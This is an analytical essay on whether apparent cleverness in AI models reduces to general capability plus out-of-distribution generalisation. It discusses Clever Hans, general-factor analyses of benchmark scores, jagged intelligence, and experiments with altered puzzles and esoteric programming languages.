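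Explaining away one performance also does not explain away others. Pfungst was certain that Hans could not count, but he warned against generalising from a domesticated animal that had led an unnatural life. He also refused to return to Descartes' theory that animals are machines. Psychologists have since studied how chimpanzees, crows and other animals represent numbers. Similarly, models' memory of public programming tasks is weak evidence about how they solved the private games in ARC-AGI-3. A sceptic can fairly respond that each new test needs its own controls, and that past shortcuts are a reason to run them before drawing conclusions from a score.

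An AI system can't copy the answer to a problem that no one has solved, and no questioner can give the answer away by accident. An open problem therefore resembles the tests of the horse Clever Hans in which neither von Osten nor Pfungst knew the sum. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Steven Strogatz mentions the unit distance problem, one of many that Paul Erdős left unsolved. An AI system solved it by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that people hadn't really tried before.

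Mitchell considers such a combination creative, but wants to know how many wrong paths the system took and how it recognised the right one. She recalls an early program by Douglas Lenat that also looked for new mathematics by combining ideas. It produced hundreds of combinations, mostly junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. If the newer system worked similarly, people who saw only the successful attempt may have overestimated its insight. The solution would still be correct and new, so the system's capability would be real.

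Sceptics about machine intelligence often accept that machines can outperform people. Krakauer and colleagues think it unproven that language models are intelligent, but expect many of their capabilities to exceed those of people, as calculators have done in arithmetic for over a century. Even Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was far better than most people at noticing tiny movements. The view that appearances mislead is most convincing as a reason to investigate each impressive result before explaining it. If a solution still seems ingenious after observers have looked for copies in the training data, ruled out shortcuts and seen the failed attempts, their ignorance no longer explains why it seems so, and one of the other three views must explain it instead.

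## Whether general capability is one ability or many

The reduction treats general capability, G, as a single quantity. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number by design, so the score doesn't show whether a single ability produces it. A model could instead have dozens of separate abilities that have all improved in recent years. If one of these is a talent for ingenious solutions, two models with the same overall score could differ in cleverness.

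Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at spatial puzzles. Spearman explained the pattern by a single general intelligence, which he called g. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that such tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that researchers have found similar patterns in orangutans, dogs and deer. Researchers now apply similar statistics to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

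### How principal component analysis works

Suppose five models take three tests and get these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 60 |

The columns are similar. Mathematics correlates at 0.9 with each of the other tests, and coding correlates at 0.8 with images. Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a table like this can be summarised by a single number per model.

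Rescaling each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 makes the total variance of the three tests 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most between models, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Without that limit, bigger weights would always increase the variance. Here the weights are 0.59 for mathematics and 0.57 for each of the other two tests, so the component is almost a simple average. Its variance, called an eigenvalue, is 2.73, or 91% of the total.

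The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. In this table, it is the coding score minus the image score, which is positive for A and E and negative for B and D. It accounts for 7% of the variance, and a third component accounts for the remaining 2%. Researchers call the first component a general factor when it is this large and all its weights are positive. Factor analysis, a related method, focuses on the variation that tests share rather than the variation specific to each test.

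A general factor summarises the scores without explaining them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. One can accept the regularity and doubt the capacity, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson did in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will typically share 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. The first principal component of five such tests would account for about 68% of the variance, even though no test-taker had any general ability.

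### The deep world and the contingent world

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise this one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

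AI research has produced both narrow systems and broader ones. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether general capability is one ability or many. If A to E in the table are successive models from one company, the company may have found a way to make each model generally more able than the last, or its mathematics, coding and image teams may each have made steady progress without helping one another. Either history could produce exactly these scores, with the first component accounting for 91% of the variance. Comparisons between companies are ambiguous in the same way, because a company with more money can afford more work on everything.

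Telling the worlds apart requires deliberately improving one ability and checking whether others improve too. Spiesberger and his colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of reasoning problems, and the gain did not carry over to a related benchmark. This is weak evidence for the contingent world.

As another test, Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. If general capability is one deep ability, they should. But people outside the companies don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. The choice of benchmark could also be biased, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

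Developers' spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, also suggests a contingent world. If one ability determined performance on every task, so much separate work would seem unnecessary. But as the Epoch AI post acknowledges, practice in one industry might transfer very well to others.

### What the general factor stands for

Ilić and Gignac have the largest sample. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were close copies, so a few popular models could have dominated the results. They used a clustering program to remove redundant models, then removed those with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which left 591. Less strict filtering gave very similar results.

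The analysis used 12 tests meant to cover reasoning, mathematics, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. In one test, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. The analysis produced a strong general factor and a smaller one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. According to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for around 66% of the variance.

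Ilić and Gignac call this factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it is intelligence. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines intelligence in terms of completing novel goals, and argues that current AI training and testing can be expected to produce achievement or expertise instead. Good marks in every subject don't by themselves show whether a pupil learns unusually fast or studied hard for every exam. Krakauer reads Ilić and Gignac as concluding that the factor is achievement, though their own summary leaves the question open. If he is right, the factor measures G and is weak evidence about O, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

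The factor may also largely reflect size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher factor scores, with diminishing returns. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns argues that when researchers ignore size, the abilities they extract often turn out to be proxies for it. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns applied this model to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. The estimated capabilities also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a rival method did.

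This is weaker evidence against the deep world than it may seem, because if making a model larger raises a single underlying ability, the general factor will follow size there too. Kearns's better predictions are stronger evidence for several abilities than the factor's disappearance is.

### Where the general factor stops

Epoch AI's own analysis used newer and more varied benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Epoch AI then compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape. Only the second was large enough to be of interest, and even that was borderline.

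The second component gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of image understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and carry out long tasks, and this did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

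Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come close to running the test with unusual benchmarks that Epoch AI suggests. They first ran a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models their own benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapted from three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the model completes a 3×3 grid of patterns with one missing. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. In the third, it matches cards by a rule, such as colour or shape, that it has to discover and that changes without warning.

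The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. One would expect this in the deep world, since few developers are likely to have trained their models specifically to search boxes for tokens. But scores on the pattern grids correlated at only 0.09 with the same average when the models received the grids as pictures. With a sample of ten, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the low figure is only weak evidence of a separate ability.

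Any separate ability here probably has more to do with seeing than with reasoning. The models found all three tests harder with pictures than with text. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one picture version of the box search and 0.99 when it also got a written description that added no new information. Epoch AI's second component also separates image tests from others. A model that misreads pictures will fail some problems for reasons unrelated to ingenuity, so neither result suggests that cleverness is a separate ability.

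### Why the percentages are not comparable

The four analyses report very different sizes for the general factor.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that Krakauer's models have more general ability than Epoch AI's. One reason is the number of tests. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

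r + (1 − r) / K.

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component's share of the variance is 75% for two tests and 54% for twelve. The share also depends on which tests are chosen. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics, while Epoch AI's include images and a factory-building game. Epoch AI also filled gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models, and two of the four analyses used factor analysis instead of principal components.

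Progress over time also inflates the figures. If someone gave spelling, arithmetic and drawing tests to children aged 5 to 15, the first component would mostly reflect age. Similarly, models from 2025 do better than those from 2023 at nearly everything. Suppose a model's release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each of five tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. Each pair of tests will still correlate at 0.6, and the first component will account for 68% of the variance. The 60% figure is realistic, since Krakauer found that release dates accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in his tests.

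He therefore fitted a straight line to the scores on each test over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations between tests remained positive. So time explains part of the general factor in his data, but models that are good for their date in one field still tend to be good for their date in others. Age is less of a problem for Ilić and Gignac because developers submitted most of the models within a few months of one another, though the models differed greatly in size.

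### Whether models are becoming more specialised

Eigenvalues can also give a rough answer to the question of how many abilities there are. The effective number of dimensions is

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares).

For five unrelated tests, all the eigenvalues are 1 and the effective number of dimensions is 25/5, or 5. For five tests that rank and space the models identically, the first eigenvalue is 5, the others are 0, and the effective number is 1. Krakauer's eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. Their sum is 5.03 (it should be 5, but the difference is negligible), the square of that sum is 25.30, and the sum of their squares is 20.39. The effective number of dimensions is therefore 25.30/20.39, or about 1.2. After he removed the time trend, it was about 1.6.

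Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. He divided the models into four periods and analysed their scores on four tests.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that companies at first all trained larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, some companies turned to models that reason at length, while others specialised in different ways.

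The last figure can't support this. Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models, which removes any real connection between tests, and calculated how large the first component would be by chance. With seven models, its share was 64% or more about one time in twenty. The last period has only four models, so chance affects the result much more, and he accepts that this is too little data for a statistical test. The fall from 92% to 80% is better evidence, but it rests on only 15 models. The earlier period was also about twice as long as the later one, so general progress may have inflated the earlier figure more.

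Krakauer also reports that once he removed the general factor, the scores on most pairs of tests were negatively correlated. He takes this as a sign that improving one ability weakens another. However, much of this pattern comes from the method. When the general factor is nearly an average of the scores, removing it leaves each model's differences from its own average. Those differences have to add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, the correlations will average about −0.25 even if there is no trade-off between abilities, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

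### Jagged intelligence

Models fail at some very easy tasks, which may seem odd if they have a strong general ability. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this unevenness "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that it's not always obvious which is which. He thinks people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell similarly argues in her essay for The Yale Review that one skill often predicts related skills in people but not in AI.

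In a well-known example, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. The blogger chorrocks suggests in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that the short distance pushes a model towards walking, because people usually write about walking such distances, and that only the purpose of the trip points to driving.

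For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the software company Opper asked each model whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed. Eleven models answered correctly on the first attempt, but only five were right in all ten further attempts. Those five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from an earlier generation, while GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten. Opper has since put the question to newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 said to drive, because the car itself has to be at the car wash, while GPT-5.5 said to walk. Another model correctly recommended driving, but partly for the poor reason that it would avoid walking with a wet car. These were single answers, and the companies behind Claude and GPT have both released stronger models since, but the problem evidently persisted through several generations of models.

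Jaggedness is compatible with a general factor. A general factor means that models which do better than others on one test tend to do better than others on the next, even if each model is much better at some tasks than at others. If every image score in the invented table were 30 points lower, all five models would be much worse at images than at mathematics, but the correlations and components would not change. Benchmarks also average over hundreds of questions, so a few strange failures have little effect on a score.

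Chollet went further, telling The Indian Express in April 2026 that AI has no general intelligence, only "a lot of different skills", a view close to the contingent world. At the time, the leading models scored below 1% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Those scores have since risen rapidly, which weakens the case for this view.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that bizarre mistakes do not show that a system lacks general intelligence. They consider a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. AI systems work very differently from human brains, so we should expect different tasks to be easy for them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the familiar human kind.

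Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image recognition program that had identified the object now gives it an absurd label. Critics have concluded that such programs never understood the categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people are also easy to fool in ways that would look ridiculous to a being with different eyes. Optical illusions make us misjudge lengths and colours, and nobody regards this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

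The argument works against anyone who dismisses a system because of a single failure such as the car wash. It applies equally to success. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a high IQ test score doesn't show that an AI system has the broad abilities that usually go with such a score in people. But a system that failed at enough kinds of task would still not be very general, because generality on their definition depends on how wide a range of goals a system can achieve. Haznitrama and colleagues offer some evidence of how strange current systems are. They compared which versions of their box and card tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. The pattern for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as closely as people's patterns match one another, while the other eight models showed almost no match or the opposite pattern.

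Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. Any such scale has to weight different tasks, and other weights would be about as plausible but give a different result. This goes beyond Lewis's objection that capability scores have no meaningful unit, because reducing cleverness to broad capability doesn't require units but does require at least a rough order.

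A supporter of the general factor can answer that principal component analysis takes its weights from the data. When tests correlate strongly, most reasonable weights produce a similar ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, but correlations between benchmarks are fairly strong. This answer seems good for the tasks that benchmarks cover, but it doesn't extend to abilities such as grasping objects or responding to people's emotions, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel also count as intelligent and which few of these benchmarks test.

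### What each answer means for the reduction

In the deep world, the reduction would be easy to defend. A single ability would explain success in mathematics, coding and everything else, and presumably ingenious solutions too. Because this ability would work across apparently unrelated tasks, it should also help with problems the model wasn't trained to solve, so G and O would largely measure the same thing. Two models with the same G should then rarely differ in cleverness.

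In the contingent world, G would be only an average of separate abilities, and a developer could train or neglect ingenuity like any other. Two models might have the same G because one is more ingenious and the other knows more. If G has to be a single number, it would not capture that difference. A defender of the reduction could replace G with a separate score for each ability, as long as "ingenuity" was not one of the abilities scored.

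In a contingent world, where each new kind of success needs its own training, a model that gives an ingenious answer has probably practised similar problems. This would also support the view that apparent cleverness is misleading. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". An observer who doesn't know how much the training covered could easily mistake wide preparation for inventiveness.

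The evidence so far suggests a substantial general factor with some specialisation on top of it. Even a large general factor leaves room for differences between models with the same general score. If the factor accounts for 90% of the variance in a typical test, the spread (standard deviation) of those models' scores on that test will still be about 32% of the spread among all models (the square root of the remaining 10%). The spread rises to 48% if the factor accounts for 77% of the variance, and to 71% if it accounts for 50%, which is Epoch AI's figure. Some of this spread is measurement error, but real differences in ingenuity could easily be part of it.

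Researchers could look for such a difference by adding a column of blind cleverness ratings to the table of scores. If the ratings correlated with the general factor about as strongly as their reliability allowed, the deep version of the reduction would gain a good deal of support.

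## What happens when problems leave the training data

According to the reduction, general capability and out-of-distribution generalisation together explain all apparent cleverness. If generalisation always rose and fell with capability, it would add nothing to the explanation, and the reduction would amount to the view that cleverness is broad capability. But if equally capable models can perform very differently on unfamiliar problems, generalisation explains something that an overall score misses. Experiments with altered and unfamiliar problems can help show which is true, although researchers often have to guess how unfamiliar a problem is.

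### Kinds of shift

Variations on the tournament puzzle illustrate most of the ways a problem can differ from the training examples. Suppose a model has learned only that a knockout tournament with 137 players needs 136 matches. The smallest difference is in the wording or the numbers. If 212 boxers enter, the same argument gives 211 bouts.

The problem is harder if the rules change. If players drop out only after a second defeat, the 136 players who don't win suffer 272 defeats between them, and the winner may have lost once, so the tournament takes 272 or 273 matches. A model can adapt to this if it learned to count defeats, but it will get the answer wrong if it learned to subtract one from the number of players.

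Some tests combine familiar parts in a new way. An example would be counting the matches in a tournament where 32 players are split into eight groups of four. Everyone plays everyone else in their group once, and the best two from each group enter a knockout. The groups need 48 matches and the knockout needs 15, which makes 63. A model's training data could include many leagues and knockouts but no problem that combines them.

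Problems can also be longer or more complex than the training examples. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two, since a very long row of identical letters is trivial, while a short logic puzzle may take many steps. The paper calls a problem out-of-distribution in complexity if even its simplest solution is more complex than the solution to any training example. For instance, a model that knows the Roman numerals II, IV and XX might be given LXXXIX, which it has to break down into 50 + 10 + 10 + 10 + (10 − 1). The formal definition, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on shortest descriptions, so the paper suggests counting reasoning steps or objects in practical tests.

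A test can keep the same problem but require the answer in an unfamiliar programming language. Adding two numbers takes one short line in Python, a popular language, but is awkward in Brainfuck, which has only eight commands and works on a row of memory cells. To add 3 to 4, a Brainfuck program subtracts 1 from the first cell, moves to the second, adds 1, moves back and repeats until the first cell reaches 0. An unfamiliar language usually makes the solution longer too, so a model may fail because of the language, the length or both.

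### Whether a problem is new to the model

Companies seldom disclose what their models learned from, so outsiders usually have to infer that a problem is out-of-distribution, and sometimes they just assume it. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four models the code for diagrams of pulley systems and asked how much each system reduced the force needed to lift a weight. They "deem it unlikely" that the models had trained systematically on such problems. The best model was right 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible answers. Its estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which suggests that it partly relied on counting them.

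Uncertainty about the training data matters more for successes than for failures. If the pulley problems were in the training data after all, the models' poor results would count even more against them. But if a model had solved them all, nobody could tell whether it had generalised or had been trained on them.

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, offer better evidence that the problems are new to the models. They test models on five esoteric programming languages, which are designed to be strange or difficult and which hardly anyone uses. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language in which programs look like plays. They add that companies have no economic reason to train models on languages without commercial uses. The models are therefore unlikely to have seen much code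 in these languages, but 2,028 projects still contain far more Brainfuck than a person would need to learn it.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, so researchers can calculate how far apart two of them are. A model learned one language, either through additional training or from examples in its prompt, and was then tested on five others, each further from the first. With both methods, it did well only on the nearest. Success on a slightly unfamiliar problem may therefore reveal little about performance on a very unfamiliar one, even though both are called "out-of-distribution".

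A test can also be unfamiliar in ways other than its problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a benchmark for language models defines a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, and that developers may specialise in that distribution. A model could then do well on new problems in a familiar format, yet do badly on old problems when the format changes.

### Whether generalisation adds anything to capability

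The best evidence that generalisation follows capability comes from image recognition, where researchers can control the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models. They trained each model on images from one source, then measured its accuracy on unseen images from that source and on images from a different source. The images from different sources included satellite photographs from later years and pictures from wildlife cameras in new places.

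Most models did worse on the unfamiliar images, but by a predictable amount. In one comparison of 1,060 models, accuracy on familiar images accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set. For satellite photographs the figure was 98.4%. In an experiment on the newly collected set, older methods followed the same trend as modern neural networks. Training for longer, or on more images from the same source, only moved a model along the trend.

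The trend is a straight line only when accuracy is plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 on that scale, and a model that gets 80% of familiar images right gets 60% of unfamiliar ones right. A model on the same line that gets 95% of familiar images right would get about 85% of unfamiliar ones right. The gap halves from 20 points to 10, although the second model generalises exactly as one would expect from its performance on familiar images. A shrinking gap is therefore not enough to show that a model has a special talent for new problems.

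Researchers measure such a talent by comparing each model with the trend. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond what the trend predicts from its accuracy on familiar data. In symbols,

ρ = A_out − β(A_in),

where A_in and A_out are the model's accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data and β is the trend. If the trend predicts 60% and the model gets 68%, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points. If it gets 60%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it is right about most of the unfamiliar images.

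High effective robustness isn't always useful. Suppose developers modify the model that scores 80% on familiar images and 60% on unfamiliar ones, and its scores fall to 70% and 55%. The trend predicts about 47% on unfamiliar images for a model that scores 70% on familiar ones, so the new version has an effective robustness of 8 points even though it is worse on both. The researchers therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the unfamiliar images, here a loss of 5 points. They tested 204 models and found only a few with gains on both measures.

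Effective robustness, ρ, measures fairly exactly whether O adds anything to G. If accuracy on familiar problems stands in for G, ρ is the part of O that G does not predict. If ρ were always zero, the reduction would not need O.

Effective robustness is not always zero. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, lies well above the usual trend. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to the distribution of its training data. It also notes that changing only the number of training images, and not their distribution, does not affect effective robustness.

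The trend can also break down completely. When Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The models looked equally capable on a standard test, but only some had learned something that worked elsewhere.

These results may not apply to language models. Companies keep their training data secret, so nobody can construct one test that is certainly familiar to a model and another that is certainly not. The inconsistent correlations that Boglioni and colleagues found also suggest that a language model may have high effective robustness to one kind of shift and low or negative effective robustness to another.

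### Changed numbers and changed rules

Two well-known tests of altered problems are now mostly of historical interest because companies have since replaced the models tested. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 36 + 45 is 82. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse at this than at ordinary arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered most models' scores, and adding irrelevant remarks, such as that some of the kiwis being counted were small, lowered them further.

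In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) later gave language models an even simpler problem: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They made four versions with different numbers, none above 7, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

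A model that understood the problem should do about equally well on all four versions, but GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. An average score would not show this difference. A model that always gets two versions right and the other two wrong scores 50%, as does a model that gets each version right half the time, but only the first model's accuracy depends on which numbers appear.

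The researchers also asked control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. The models answered these reliably whichever numbers were used, so their errors on the original question can't come from misreading numbers, failing to add or misinterpreting the word "sister". The controls make those errors much better evidence of poor generalisation than a low score alone would be.

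After additional training on the problem, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from zero to strong performance on all the versions. A developer could easily fix this failure by adding such problems to the training data, whether or not the model improved on related ones.

Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, did clearly better than conventional ones, but their results still varied widely. These models are no longer among the leading ones, but newer models showed a similar weakness in the 2026 riddle experiment, at least when they answered without extended reasoning. Some later models also got the car wash question wrong.

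### Longer and more complex problems

Samiei and colleagues argue that training on more data can't by itself solve the problem of complexity, because one can always invent a task that needs a more complex solution than any in the training data. Such a task always exists, but a model won't necessarily fail it if it has learned a procedure that it can keep applying. Children, for example, learn to add numbers of any length from examples with only a few digits.

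There is evidence that models often go wrong on problems outside their training data. Sharma and Chopra cite *ConvexBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise a mathematical property of functions built in layers. The leading models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, fell from about 1.0 with two layers to about 0.2 with 100.

The best-known dispute about such failures concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size,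 and they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size. The researchers concluded that these models had a fundamental limit.

Critics replied that the fault lay largely in the test. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions exceeded their output limit. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The test included such cases and counted the models as wrong. Lawsen also reported that models did well on a large Tower of Hanoi when he asked them to write a program that prints the moves rather than list every move themselves.

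Even without a limit on space, small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve about 97% of the five-disk puzzles and 36% of the ten-disk ones. The model is equally good at each move in both cases, even though the fall looks like a collapse of reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues make the related criticism that varying difficulty and length introduces confounds. Their own problem avoids these because all its versions are equally hard.

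The critics are right about the largest puzzles, but their objections don't explain all the failures. Shojaee and colleagues report that a model which could solve the five-disk puzzle, with its 31 moves, failed the river crossing with three pairs. That river crossing can be solved in 11 crossings, so the model didn't fail because the puzzle was impossible or because it lacked space for the answer. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen few larger river crossings in training. If so, the models did better on a familiar puzzle with a long solution than on a less familiar one with a short solution, as one would expect if they generalised poorly.

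It is also unclear why writing a program should count as avoiding the problem. Samiei and colleagues contrast language models with people, who can multiply long numbers reliably given enough attention and memory. But most people need paper for this, and nobody takes that as a sign that they don't understand multiplication. A test that gives a model no equivalent of paper measures how well it can keep track of a long calculation. That is a real ability, but it is rarely what people have in mind when they call a solution ingenious.

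### Unfamiliar programming languages

Results in the esoteric languages show even more clearly how much test conditions matter. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list, and gave them to five models. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five esoteric languages, and none solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels.

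The models had the full documentation of each language, and in some conditions they could revise a program up to five times after seeing what it did. Three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. Examples help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. According to Sharma and Chopra, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* found that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

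The researchers analysed GPT-5.4's errors, which differed by programming language. In the rarest languages, most of its programs broke the rules of the language and would not run. In Whitespace, for instance, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, but the model often added visible characters. In Brainfuck, its programs usually ran, but many gave the wrong output because of small slips, such as moving one memory cell too far. It had often recognised the right method but couldn't translate it correctly into code.

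These results seemed to show that the models' programming skill hardly generalised. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested six models with better tools on the same problems in four of the languages. The models could edit files, test their programs any number of times, keep their work from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%.

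The two strongest models often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck themselves, though nothing in the instructions suggested this approach. Opus 4.6, for example, first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed the tests. The model then wrote a Python program that generated a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed. In Python it could name the memory cells and reuse parts that worked, so it no longer had to keep track of every cell.

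When the researchers barred GPT-5.4 from using Python to generate the code, it solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 79 when it could. Even 29 is far more than its best result of 5 in the earlier study. Better opportunities for testing evidently helped a good deal, and using Python helped even more.

A programmer might well call it clever to write Python that generates Brainfuck code. Doing so seems to involve both capability and generalisation. The models were already very good at Python, and programs that write other programs are common in software engineering, so the general idea was probably in their training data. Applying it to Brainfuck without being told to took some generalisation. The case doesn't obviously require a further talent for ingenuity.

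When the researchers described the strategy in words to three weaker models, the models hardly improved. The researchers then gave them working Python parts for building such programs, without any solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. At least for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, the main obstacle was building the tools rather than thinking of the strategy. This supports the view that cleverness is broad capability, since a good idea helped these models little without the skill to carry it out.

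The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence that generalisation and capability do not always go together. The table compares the models on two ordinary programming benchmarks and on the esoteric languages.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 82.1% | 66.3% |
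| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 81.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.2% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 83.9% | 11.3% |

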